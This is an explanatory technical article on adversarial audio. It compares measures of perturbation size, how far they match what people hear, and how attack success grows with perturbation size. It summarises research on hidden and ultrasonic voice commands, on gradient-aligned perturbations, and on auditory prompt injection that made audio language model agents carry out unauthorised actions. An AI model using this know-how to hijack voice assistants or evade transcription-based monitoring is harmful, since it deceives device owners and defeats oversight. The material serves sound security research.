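# Perturbation size, perceived distortion and attack success in adversarial audio

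## What is adversarial audio, and which quantities have to be kept apart?

Adversarial audio is sound deliberately altered or created so that a machine-learning model misinterprets it or carries out a command that people don't understand when they hear it. Examples include a recording of the word "lock" that a voice assistant transcribes as "open", and a burst of hiss that makes a phone take a picture. The usual target is a speech recogniser, a model that turns speech into text. Researchers have also successfully attacked systems that identify speakers and, more recently, audio language models, which take in sound and respond in text or speech.

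Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether people must be unable to notice the change. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) defines an adversarial sample as one that people cannot tell from the original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define it more widely, as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. The wider definition is more useful for studying what people hear, because the narrow one excludes audible differences by definition.

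### Sound as numbers

A computer stores sound as a list of samples, which are measurements of the waveform taken at regular intervals. Speech recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples a second (a sampling rate of 16 kHz), each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so a one-second spoken command is a list of 16,000 numbers. In the simplest attacks, the attacker starts with an original recording, the carrier *x*, and adds a number to each sample. The list of added numbers is the perturbation *δ*, and the model receives *x* + *δ*.

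Engineers compare the strength of two sounds in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. The difference in decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of amplitudes or, equivalently, 10 times the logarithm of the ratio of powers. Multiplying the amplitude by ten adds 20 dB, and halving it subtracts about 6 dB. A decibel figure needs a reference, which in this field is usually the carrier. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe ordinary recordings as phrases they chose. The peak of their perturbations was on average 31 dB below the peak of the carrier, or roughly one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

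Decibels, however, measure physical intensity rather than perceived loudness. According to *SoK*, a review of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a sound's intensity must increase by a factor of eight, or about 9 dB, for it to seem twice as loud.

### From waveform to text

Speech is a string of phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words in a language. "Lock" has three phonemes, and adding one at the front makes "clock". A speech recogniser has to recover phonemes or similar units from the audio samples, and Abdullah and colleagues describe the usual method.

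The system first removes stretches without speech and filters out high frequencies. It then cuts the remaining audio into overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a small set of numbers called features. The classic method measures the strength of each frequency in the frame, rescales the result to match the ear's uneven sensitivity, takes logarithms, and keeps only the components that carry most of the information. Next, a model, nowadays a neural network, assigns probabilities to the possible characters or phonemes in each frame. For "lock", the raw output might be a string like "llo-ockk". A decoder then searches for the most likely wording, and might give LOCK 90% and LOOK 7%. To make the system output LOOK instead, an attacker only has to alter the audio so that LOOK becomes more probable than LOCK.

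The feature step discards much of the information in the audio. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) attacked CMU Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser that reduces a frame of 410 samples to 13 numbers and then adds their rates of change. Many different waveforms must therefore produce nearly the same features, and people may clearly hear the differences that the machine has discarded. Conversely, a change too faint for a person to care about can make the network produce a different transcript.

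Audio language models keep the front half of this arrangement and replace the back half. Some convert sound into discrete tokens used alongside text tokens, some feed continuous features into the language model through an adapter, and a few do both (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*). In these models, sound can be material to analyse or an instruction to follow. An altered recording may therefore make the model take an action, such as sending an email, as well as spoil a transcript.

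### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser returns any wrong output. If the spoken word is "lock", any other output counts. A targeted attack needs one particular output, such as OPEN. This is harder, but Abdullah and colleagues point out that the difficulty depends on the pair of words. For example, "lock" is probably easier to turn into CLOCK than into OPEN.

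Opinions differ on whether untargeted attacks matter. Carlini and Wagner thought them mostly uninteresting for speech, because turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" achieves little. *TransferBreaker* (2026) disagrees because some attackers only want to make machine transcription unreliable, so that they can evade content moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring. Both positions hold up because they concern different amounts of damage. A transcript with most of its words wrong can help an attacker avoid detection, which a single misspelling does not.

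An attacker who tailors a perturbation to a single recording can exploit that recording's peculiarities. A universal perturbation needs more distortion because it is one fixed sound that has to work on recordings the attacker has never heard. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, first tried perturbations made for individual spoken commands and judged them "undoubtedly imperceptible". They used universal ones in their listening experiment because the greater distortion gave listeners something to judge.

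Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal weights, and can calculate how to change each sample to push the output in the desired direction. A black-box attacker knows little beyond the task the model performs, though authors use "black-box" loosely. In Carlini and colleagues, the black-box attacker may test sounds on the recogniser and see the results. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker never consults the target while making the sound, and instead uses a public stand-in model in the hope that the sound will also work on the target.

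*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can do, since commercial systems rarely expose their internals. Practical attacks have come closer to that bound because many developers now publish the weights of their audio language models or of closely related models. Chen and colleagues used sounds generated on their own machines to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft carry out unauthorised actions.

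Audio attacks also differ in how the sound reaches the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides them into digital attacks, where the model receives the altered file itself, and physical attacks, where the sound usually travels over the air from a loudspeaker to a microphone. Room noise and imperfect equipment can wipe out a delicate perturbation on the way.

### Size, hearing and success

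Perturbation size is a physical measure that a program can compute from the original and altered waveforms. Perceived distortion is how altered the sound seems to a person, and only human listeners can judge it. Attack success is the share of altered sounds for which the model gives a wrong output or, in a targeted attack, the attacker's chosen output.

Papers readily infer perceived distortion from perturbation size. Carlini and Wagner called their perturbations nearly inaudible, citing the decibel figure and inviting readers to listen to the samples, though they acknowledged that the measure might be imperfect. Vadillo and Santana tested this kind of inference with 18 listeners and concluded that the usual measures do not reliably indicate how similar two sounds seem.

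In an extreme case, delaying a recording by a thousandth of a second and subtracting the original can leave a difference as strong as the recording itself, yet nobody would hear the delay. Sample-by-sample comparison is almost pointless for some newer attacks. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* converts speech into learned features, alters them, and uses a vocoder (a network that synthesises sound from features) to rebuild the entire waveform. Rebuilding would change the samples even if the attacker altered no features.

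Researchers also count attack success differently, so two success rates of 80% may measure very different things. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. Vadillo and Santana counted every recording whose predicted command changed, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports error rates.

An attack's success rate also depends on which model is tested and when. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) replayed older hidden commands to newer recognisers, which were harder to fool; some transcribed "tweet goodbye" as just "goodbye". In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues found that perturbations optimised against one recogniser almost never worked on another, even when they had trained the second in the same way on the same data.

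### Four questions about the listener

Asking whether people can hear an attack hides at least four separate questions:

1. Does the listener notice a change?
2. Does the sound seem suspicious?
3. Does the listener understand the original words?
4. Does the listener hear the attacker's message?

People usually need a comparison to notice a change. Someone who has never heard the clean recording may attribute a faint hiss to a cheap microphone. Chen and colleagues exploit this by shaping their perturbation to resemble the natural echo of a room, so that a listener who does hear something has an innocent explanation. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between inputs that people cannot tell from the original and inputs that merely arouse no suspicion. The second standard is much easier for an attacker to meet.

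A listener can also notice the alteration without hearing the hidden message. Vadillo and Santana describe two earlier studies in which researchers hid voice commands in songs. Almost no participants heard speech, but a considerable share reported an abnormal noise. If the researchers had asked only about speech, they would have concluded that the attacks were undetectable.

Whether listeners detect the message also depends on the task they are given. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used synthetic commands that earlier listeners had failed to write down, and found that people could still tell which of two clips contained speech. That may be enough for a phone's owner, because suspecting that something has just spoken to the phone is a reason to check it. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) reports invented words that triggered the assistant although no listener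 heard the command in them, and some listeners heard an unrelated meaning rather than noise.

Understanding the original words is largely independent of all this. A voice under heavy crackle is obviously altered and may still be perfectly clear.

### Two opposite families

Lepori and Firestone divide adversarial inputs, by their own account crudely, into "perturbed" and "fooling" examples. For audio the division looks like this:

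| Family | What a person hears | What the machine hears |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, speech as carrier | The original sentence, perhaps with faint noise | A different sentence |
| Perturbed, music as carrier | The music, perhaps with faint noise | A spoken command |
| Fooling | Noise or garbled sound | A spoken command |

Distortion plays opposite roles in perturbed recordings and fooling sounds. An attacker perturbing a recording tries to change it as little as possible, whereas a fooling sound is deliberately distorted so that people can't make out the words, but only to the point where the recogniser can still transcribe them. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues started from a spoken command and removed as much of it as they could while keeping it recognisable to the machine. Carlini and colleagues later built some commands without a starting recording, and perturbation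 size is undefined for those because there is no original to subtract.

Ultrasonic commands fit neither family. *DolphinAtack* (2017) describes commands sent at frequencies above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing, which the microphone's hardware shifts into the audible range. People can't hear the transmitted commands, so they have no distortion to rate. But according to *Light Commands* (2020), turning up the transmitter eventually makes the hidden command audible.

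### When it matters that somebody notices

A noticeable attack can still succeed, depending on who is listening and what they want. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or other obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Similarly, a speaker may want to evade automatic transcription while a friend at the other end still understands, in which case it hardly matters whether the changes are noticeable. Someone who plays altered audio to an audio language model to get forbidden answers is both the attacker and the user, and Chen and colleagues remark that such a person also has minimal need for stealth.

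An outsider who attacks somebody else's device has more reason to worry about the owner hearing the attack, though the owner may hear it and ignore it. Vaidya and colleagues imagine a loudspeaker in a lift playing a garbled command to the passengers' phones. Everyone would hear it, but they assume people would ignore it because odd electronic noises are common even in quiet offices. The attack would still be noticed if the owner were looking at the screen. Carlini and colleagues note that a beep announcing an accepted command is a useful defence only if the owner is there to hear it and can still undo the action. A spoken reply from the assistant also reveals the attack, however quiet the perturbation was.

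In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. The closest case since then is one that Chen and colleagues study, in which a third party tampers with a meeting recording or online video before a user gives it to an assistant. The user may well be listening while the model works. Their attack succeeded in 79% to 96% of trials on average across 13 models. Even this attacker only needs the recording to sound ordinary, which is a weaker requirement than sounding identical to the original. Chen and colleagues also mention agents that fetch audio from web pages and messages by themselves, where there may be no listener to deceive.

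## How is the size of a perturbation measured?

A perturbation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a measure of size reduces that list to a single number. Papers on adversarial audio use about half a dozen such measures, and the same perturbation can be large by one measure and small by another.

The differences are easier to see in an invented one-second recording, which has 16,000 samples on the 16-bit scale, with a spoken word in the first half and a pause in the second. The largest sample of the carrier *x* is 10,000, and the perturbation *δ* is a steady hiss that changes no sample by more than 250. Some measures depend on average strength rather than peaks, usually the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the mean of the squared samples. The word has an RMS of 2,000, the pause has an RMS of 20 (faint room noise), and the hiss has an RMS of 100 throughout.

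### Measures that leave out the carrier

The L-infinity size is the largest change to any one sample:

L∞ = max |δᵢ|

One measure of a perturbation's size is the largest change it makes to any sample. If a hiss changes samples by up to 250, its size is 250. Carlini and Wagner took this measure from image research, where it is the largest change to any pixel. A limit on it is easy to enforce because a program can clip any change that exceeds the limit. But the measure ignores how many samples change, so a single click of 250 counts the same as a loud buzz that changes every sample by 250. Vadillo and Santana describe an early attack that altered only the eight lowest bits of some samples, so no sample could change by more than 255. They object that such a limit does not guarantee that the change will sound slight.

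The L2 or Euclidean size adds up the whole perturbation:

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

Here *N* is the number of samples. The hiss has an L2 size of about 12,650. L2 size counts every sample but doesn't show how the change is spread across them. One click of 250 has almost the same L2 size as a faint hiss that moves all 16,000 samples by 2. L2 size also grows with duration. Four seconds of the same hiss would have twice the L2 size of one second, without being any louder.

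Mean squared error removes the effect of duration by dividing by the number of samples:

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²) / N

For the hiss this is 10,000, the square of its RMS. The drawback is that a half-second burst of noise almost disappears from the average if the other 59.5 seconds of a recording are untouched.

Attackers often combine two measures. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) explains that Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the squared L2 size to keep the total distortion low and an L∞ limit to cap the largest value. When Carlini and Wagner tried to minimise the largest value directly, the search tended to oscillate around a solution without settling. They therefore minimised the squared L2 size under an L∞ limit, which they lowered step by step.

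None of these three formulas includes the carrier. A hiss with a peak of 250 might go unnoticed under a shout and drown out a whisper, but its measured size would be the same in both cases.

### Measures relative to the carrier

Relative peak level compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the carrier:

Relative peak level = 20 log₁₀ (max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

In the example the ratio is 250 to 10,000, or one fortieth, which gives −32 dB. Some papers reverse the sign. *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) subtracts the perturbation's level from the carrier's, so the same hiss would score +32 dB and higher figures mean quieter perturbations. Either way, the result depends on only two samples, the peak of the perturbation and the peak of the carrier. If a door slam during the recording doubled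 the carrier's peak, the perturbation would measure 6 dB quieter but remain exactly as audible during the word.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses all the samples:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ (mean of xᵢ² / mean of δᵢ²)

*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) gives the formula in this form, as a ratio of powers. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives it as 20 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two L2 sizes, which is equivalent because the number of samples cancels out. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), Xie, Cullen and colleagues argue for SNR on the grounds that L∞ and L2 limits correspond poorly to what people hear, since the ear responds to energy rather than to the size of individual samples. This objection is fair against L∞ but weaker against L2, because, as the second formula shows, SNR is itself L2 size measured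 relative to the carrier.

In the example, the carrier's mean power is (2,000² + 20²) / 2, or about 2,000,000, and the perturbation's is 100², or 10,000. The ratio of 200 gives an SNR of 23 dB. Comparing peaks instead gives 32 dB, which makes the perturbation seem smaller relative to the carrier. The two measures differ because speech is spikier than hiss. The carrier's peak is seven times its RMS, while the perturbation's peak is only two and a half times its RMS.

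The figure of 23 dB also conceals a large difference between the halves of the recording:

| Part of the recording | Carrier RMS | Perturbation RMS | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 2,000 | 100 | 26 dB |
| Pause | 20 | 100 | −14 dB |
| Whole recording | 1,414 | 100 | 23 dB |

During the pause, the hiss has five times the amplitude of the room noise. The SNR for the whole recording barely reflects this, because nearly all of the carrier's energy is in the word. The SNR would still be 23 dB if the attacker moved all of the perturbation's energy into the word.

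Segmental SNR is an attempt to deal with this. A program cuts the recording into short frames, calculates the SNR of each in decibels, and averages the results:

Segmental SNR = (SNR₁ + SNR₂ + … + SNR_M) / M

Here *M* is the number of frames. Half the frames in the example have an SNR of about 26 dB and half about −14 dB, so the average is 6 dB. The noisy pause now counts as much as the word. *Imperio* (2019), a study of attacks over the air, and *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defence, both use segmental SNR on the grounds that it assesses distortion better than ordinary SNR when the two signals are aligned in time. *Dompteur* still treats it as only an approximation of the noise that people perceive. If a frame is completely digitally silent, the carrier's power is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity too unless the program drops the frame or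 sets a floor.

Vadillo and Santana measured the word and the background in each recording separately. They defined the word as the continuous stretch holding 95% of the recording's energy and treated the rest as background. They compared mean absolute sample values as well as peaks. Within the word, almost all perturbations were well below −32 dB by either measure. In the background, the peaks still looked acceptable, but by mean level the great majority of perturbations were above −32 dB, and about half were above −20 dB.

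Another variant, scale-invariant SNR, ignores overall volume. *SoundBreak* (2026) uses it for attacks on models with three kinds of input. It rescales the carrier to fit the altered sound as closely as possible and counts only the remaining difference as noise. Doubling a recording's volume adds a second copy of the recording as the perturbation, so the ordinary SNR is 0 dB. The scale-invariant SNR is infinite because no difference remains after rescaling.

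### Large differences that people do not hear

A perturbation can be larger than the signal and still leave speech sounding the same. Reversing a recording's polarity turns every positive sample negative and every negative sample positive. The altered signal is −*x*, so the perturbation is −2*x*, twice as large as the signal, and the SNR is 20 log₁₀ (1/2), or −6 dB. Speech normally sounds the same despite this low SNR. According to *Oscillating Statistical Moments for Speech Polarity Detection* (2020), swapping a microphone's electrical connections is enough to cause such a reversal, and the ear is insensitive to it, although it can badly disrupt some speech-processing software. Scale-invariant SNR gives the reversed recording a perfect score because −*x* is the original signal multiplied by −1.

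Polarity reversal is the 180° case of a wider family of changes that shift every frequency in a sound by the same fraction of its cycle. Krishnan and Condit-Schultz (2025), in *The Perception of Phase Intercept Distortion and its Application in Data Augmentation*, tested whether people could hear these shifts. They shifted each of thirty three-second clips of music, speech and other sounds by a random angle. Listeners heard the original, then the original and the shifted version in random order, and had to say which of the last two was identical to the first. The 26 listeners were right in 389 of 780 trials (49.87%), about what guessing would produce. For speech alone they were right 45.77% of the time, also statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

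The physical changes in that experiment were large. Shifting a sound's phase by an angle θ creates a perturbation with 2 sin(θ/2) times the sound's amplitude, so any shift beyond 60° makes the perturbation stronger than the recording. Two-thirds of randomly chosen angles are beyond 60°. Keeping the SNR above 20 dB would require a shift under about 6°. Krishnan and Condit-Schultz mention one known exception to the rule that listeners can't hear such shifts. In the Wood effect, reversing the polarity of a pure tone that has been clipped on only one side of each cycle slightly changes its timbre at low frequencies. Speech and music rarely have such waveforms.

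Small delays have a similar effect on the SNR. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample at a 16 kHz sampling rate lowers the SNR to about 8 dB. A delay of eight samples, or half a millisecond, inverts the tone and lowers the SNR to −6 dB. At sixteen samples, the delayed tone matches the original again and the difference is zero.

*On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) reports the same problem in networks that clean up noisy speech. Some of the networks shifted their output by a few samples, which is less than a millisecond. People using hearing aids or phones usually don't notice delays shorter than 10 to 30 milliseconds. But a measure closely related to scale-invariant SNR ranged from −22 dB to 10 dB across networks whose output scored about equally well on automatic tests of quality and intelligibility.

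These cases help to explain why *GOMPSNR* (2026), a paper on evaluating generated audio, states that SNR has repeatedly been found to correlate poorly with hearing. *A Survey of Advancing Audio Super-Resolution and Bandwidth Extension* (2026) gives a similar warning about recordings in which a program has filled in missing high frequencies. SNR is more reliable when hiss is added to an otherwise untouched recording, since the two versions remain aligned. Even then, it doesn't measure which frequencies the hiss occupies or whether the speech covers it.

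### Where the −32 dB convention came from

Many papers treat a relative peak level of about −31 or −32 dB as the boundary of an acceptable perturbation. The number comes from Carlini and Wagner, who reported in 2018 that their perturbations averaged −31 dB but did not propose this as a limit. Their 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is nearly a fifth of the carrier's. To give readers a sense of scale, they compared −31 dB to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking, citing a signal processing textbook rather than a listening test.

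A perturbation 31 dB quieter than conversation could still be loud enough to hear. Everyday sound levels start from 0 dB, roughly the faintest sound a person can hear, and conversation is at about 60 dB, so the perturbation would be at about 29 dB. A table from CCRMA, Stanford University's computer music centre, lists an empty cinema at 30 dB and a residential area at night at 40 dB. People can hear sounds at both levels.

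The comparison also mixes two kinds of measurement. These sound levels are based on average intensity, according to the signal-processing site DSPRelated, whereas Carlini and Wagner compared peaks. In the worked example, the peaks differ by 32 dB, but the average levels during the word differ by only 26 dB. If the word plays at 60 dB, the hiss is at 34 dB and continues through the pause, when there is no speech to cover it.

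Later papers used the description as a standard. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) reported a mean level of about −32 dB for one of its perturbations and repeated the quiet-room comparison with that figure. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) returned to −31 dB and used it to judge how audible an attacker's perturbations would have to become to get past its defence. Vadillo and Santana summarised the earlier work as treating anything below −32 dB as acceptable. About 90% or more of the recordings with their own universal perturbations met this standard in every class except silence, although their listeners could often hear the difference.

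A perturbation's relative peak level depends on the recording it is added to. Under the same L2 limit, the mean was −29.5 dB for the silence class, whose recordings contain only background noise, and −40 dB or lower for the other classes.

Another convention sets the boundary at an SNR of 20 dB, where the perturbation has a tenth of the carrier's RMS amplitude. *SirenAttack* (2019) attributes this figure to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the record companies' trade body, as the minimum SNR for imperceptible noise. The paper also accepts sounds with a lower SNR, arguing that some noise is tolerable if people still understand the recording correctly. Xie and colleagues also use 20 dB and call it realistic.

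### Why limits in different papers do not match

Two more papers show how varied the limits have become. *Muting Whisper* (2024) attacks OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper by placing a 0.64-second sound, with an L∞ limit of 0.02, before the speech. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) chooses target SNRs from 0 to 40 dB and converts each into an L2 limit. The last column of the table shows each limit applied to the worked example.

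| Source | Limit | What the limit applies to | Does the example pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | L∞ of 100 to 400 | 16-bit samples | At 300 and 400 only |
| Vadillo and Santana | L2 of 0.1 | One-second recordings | No |
| Hussain and colleagues | L∞ of 500, 1,000 or 4,000 | 16-bit samples, as a starting cap | Yes |
| *Muting Whisper* | L∞ of 0.02 | A separate sound before the speech | Not comparable |
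| *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* | SNR of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 dB | Each recording, through an L2 limit | Up to 20 dB |
| Xie and colleagues | SNR of at least 20 dB | The altered three-second window | Yes, if the window is the whole recording |
| *TransferBreaker* | SNR of at least 27 dB | Each recording, through an L∞ limit | No |

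Part of the confusion comes from the amplitude scale. Much audio software divides 16-bit samples by 32,768 so that they run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the example's L∞ size is 0.0076 instead of 250, and its L2 size is 0.39 instead of 12,650. Vadillo and Santana's limit of 0.1 makes sense only on the −1 to 1 scale, because changing one 16-bit sample by a single unit gives an L2 size of 1. If the limit of 0.02 in *Muting Whisper* is also on the −1 to 1 scale, as is usual for Whisper's input, it corresponds to about 655 in 16-bit units, which is larger than Neekhara and colleagues' 400. The *Muting Whisper* limit also applies to a sound with no speech underneath it, so there is no carrier at that moment from which to calculate an SNR.

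How strict an L2 limit is depends on the audio's duration and sampling rate. Converting a recording from 16 kHz to 48 kHz triples the number of samples and raises the L2 size of the same hiss by a factor of about 1.7, though nobody would hear a difference. SNR avoids this problem but depends on which stretch of audio is used to calculate it. Xie and colleagues compare the perturbation only with the three seconds of speech it covers. If they had used a whole twelve-second recording of equally strong speech, the SNR for the same perturbation would have been 26 dB instead of 20 dB.

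Converting an L∞ limit to a relative level requires knowing the recordings the perturbation is added to. In Neekhara and colleagues' test recordings, a limit of 400 corresponded to about −30 dB on average. In Hussain and colleagues' smaller set, a size of 500 corresponded to −29.4 dB, so 400 would have been about −31 dB. For a quiet recording with a peak of 4,000, a limit of 400 would be −20 dB.

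Even a limit stated as an SNR may be stricter than it looks. *TransferBreaker* enforces its 27 dB limit by capping every sample of the perturbation at the carrier's RMS divided by 22.4. This guarantees the required SNR because a perturbation's RMS cannot exceed its peak. In the worked example, the cap would be 63, a relative peak level of −44 dB, which is far below the customary −32 dB.

No fixed correction converts one decibel measure into another. Pizzi and colleagues attacked several speech recognisers and reported both relative peak level (with the sign reversed) and segmental SNR, averaged over 300 altered recordings for each model. The two measures differed by 17 dB for one recogniser (35.4 dB and 18.5 dB) and by 27 dB for another (56.3 dB and 28.9 dB).

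## How does attack success change as the perturbation grows?

Attack success generally rises with perturbation size, but two perturbations of the same size can have very different effects because they differ in direction. Direction means which samples the attacker raises or lowers, and by how much relative to one another. A faint perturbation in a damaging direction can cause a speech recognizer to badly mistranscribe audio that it would transcribe correctly under much louder random noise.

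### Why direction matters more than size

Imagine a recogniser that bases its decision on a single linear score. It multiplies each sample xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the products:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

The transcript changes when the score passes a threshold. Suppose an attacker can change every sample by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every sample then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

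ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N|) = ε‖w‖₁

Random noise of the same size adds or subtracts ε at each sample by the toss of a coin, so most of the pushes cancel out. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²) = ε‖w‖₂

If all the weights have the same magnitude *a*, the aimed change shifts the score by ε*Na* and the random one typically shifts it by about ε√*N* *a*, so the ratio is √*N*. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, which makes the ratio about 126, or 42 dB. With weights of 0.001 and a limit of 10 units on the 16-bit scale, the aimed shift is 160 and the random one is typically about 1.3.

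When the limit applies to each sample, equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If the score depended on only one sample, the aimed change would do no better than a random change that happened to have the right sign. When the limit applies to total energy, as with a fixed SNR, the advantage is √*N* regardless of the weights, because the attacker can put more of the energy into the samples with the largest weights.

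Real recognisers are nonlinear, but they behave almost linearly under very small changes to their input. *TransferBreaker* applies this approximation to the model's loss, which measures how badly the output fits the correct transcript. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each sample. If each sample can change by at most ε, the loss can rise by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is the first formula with the gradient in place of *w*.

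The approximation fails well before a targeted attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner measured the loss for a target phrase while moving away from the same recording in two directions. When they followed the initial gradient direction, the loss fell quickly, then levelled off far above the value at which the phrase would appear. When they moved towards a perturbation already known to work, the loss fell more slowly at first but kept falling until the transcript matched. They attribute the difference to the strong non-linearity of the feature calculation and of the recurrent network's many steps. An attacker who wants a particular sentence therefore has to keep updating the direction. The initial gradient direction was still good enough to cause untargeted errors, though with more distortion than a step-by-step search needs.

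Attack success also departs from the linear picture when noise is added. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), a study of denial-of-service attacks on speech language models, added random noise to recordings that already contained a working perturbation. Weak noise did not reduce attack success, but success gradually fell once the noise was about as strong as the perturbation. The paper attributes this to the noise disturbing the adversarial direction. Random noise of that strength would barely change a linear score, so unless the attacks had only just crossed the threshold, the model's response must depend on how the audio samples combine.

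Loud noise also masks the speech, so a recogniser has less information to use whatever the direction of the noise. The linear formula leaves this effect out. The advantage of an aimed perturbation over a random one therefore isn't a fixed number of decibels and has to be measured.

### Adversarial noise against ordinary noise

In an early comparison with random noise, Neekhara and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech in 2019 with a universal perturbation about nine seconds long. They counted an attack as successful if the transcript of the altered recording had a character error rate above 50%, measured against DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean recording. Character error rate is like word error rate but counts letters instead of words. With no sample changed by more than 100 units, they reported a success rate of 65% in their discussion of the comparison but 56% in their table of test results.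 Random noise under the same limit had a success rate far below both figures.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, made the comparison for Whisper shortly after OpenAI released it. They took 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, and searched for a separate perturbation for each one. They also tested a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was trained only on LibriSpeech. Some of their word error rates are below. A rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

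| Recogniser | Clean | White noise, SNR 0 dB | Adversarial, SNR 40 dB | Adversarial, SNR 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

For Whisper large, adversarial noise at 40 dB did about as much damage as white noise at 0 dB. At 0 dB the noise is as strong as the speech, and at 40 dB it has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude. The 40 dB gap is close to the 42 dB from the linear calculation, but this is partly luck, because the calculation was for one second of sound. For ten seconds it would give 52 dB.

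The table also distinguishes robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial noise. Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and about equally accurate on clean speech, but white noise hurt the SpeechBrain model much more (89% against 52%). Olivier and Raj connect this difference with Whisper's very large and varied training data. Adversarial noise at 40 dB hurt the two models almost equally, so training on more data had made Whisper more robust to random perturbations but had barely helped against worst-case ones.

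White noise is a mild disturbance, however, compared with other people's voices, which occupy the same frequencies as the speech and can contain words of their own. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* compared adversarial perturbations with babble (many voices at once) and with a single competing talker on 918 LibriSpeech recordings. One of its two attacks maximised the recogniser's error on the correct transcript, and the other only maximised the change in the network's internal representation of the sound. The table gives the rise in word error rate, in percentage points, for a recogniser built on the speech model WavLM. Its error rate on clean speech was 4%.

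| SNR | Attack on the internal description | Attack on the transcript | Babble | Competing talker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 dB | 14 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 dB | 47 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 dB | 83 | 46 | 11 | 46 |
| 0 dB | 94 | 84 | 72 | 100 |

Here the stronger attack has an advantage of about 20 dB over babble at moderate levels of damage, since the attack does 14 points of damage at 30 dB SNR and babble does 11 points at 10 dB. Its advantage over a competing talker is only about 10 dB. At 0 dB the talker does more damage than either attack, perhaps because the recogniser transcribes some of the talker's words. The paper also tested hiss but capped its strength, so hiss can't be compared fairly with the other sounds at low SNR, where it was weaker than they were.

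A second recogniser, built on wav2vec 2.0, showed the same broad pattern. The paper gives identical error figures for both recognisers in every noise condition, which would be unlikely for two different networks. It is safer to treat the babble and talker columns as one measurement than as two that agree.

At 40 dB the attacks on WavLM had almost no effect, while Olivier and Raj's attack added more than 30 points for Whisper large and about 90 for Whisper tiny. Both the recognisers and the searches differ, and these figures don't show which difference matters more. The searches also seem to have been far from perfect. An attack that aimed directly at the transcript should spoil transcripts at least as well as one that ignored them, but in the table it was consistently worse. For wav2vec 2.0 at 10 dB, it added 23 points, while the other attack added 90. A measured success rate is therefore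 a minimum for perturbations of that size, because a better search might find a more damaging one.

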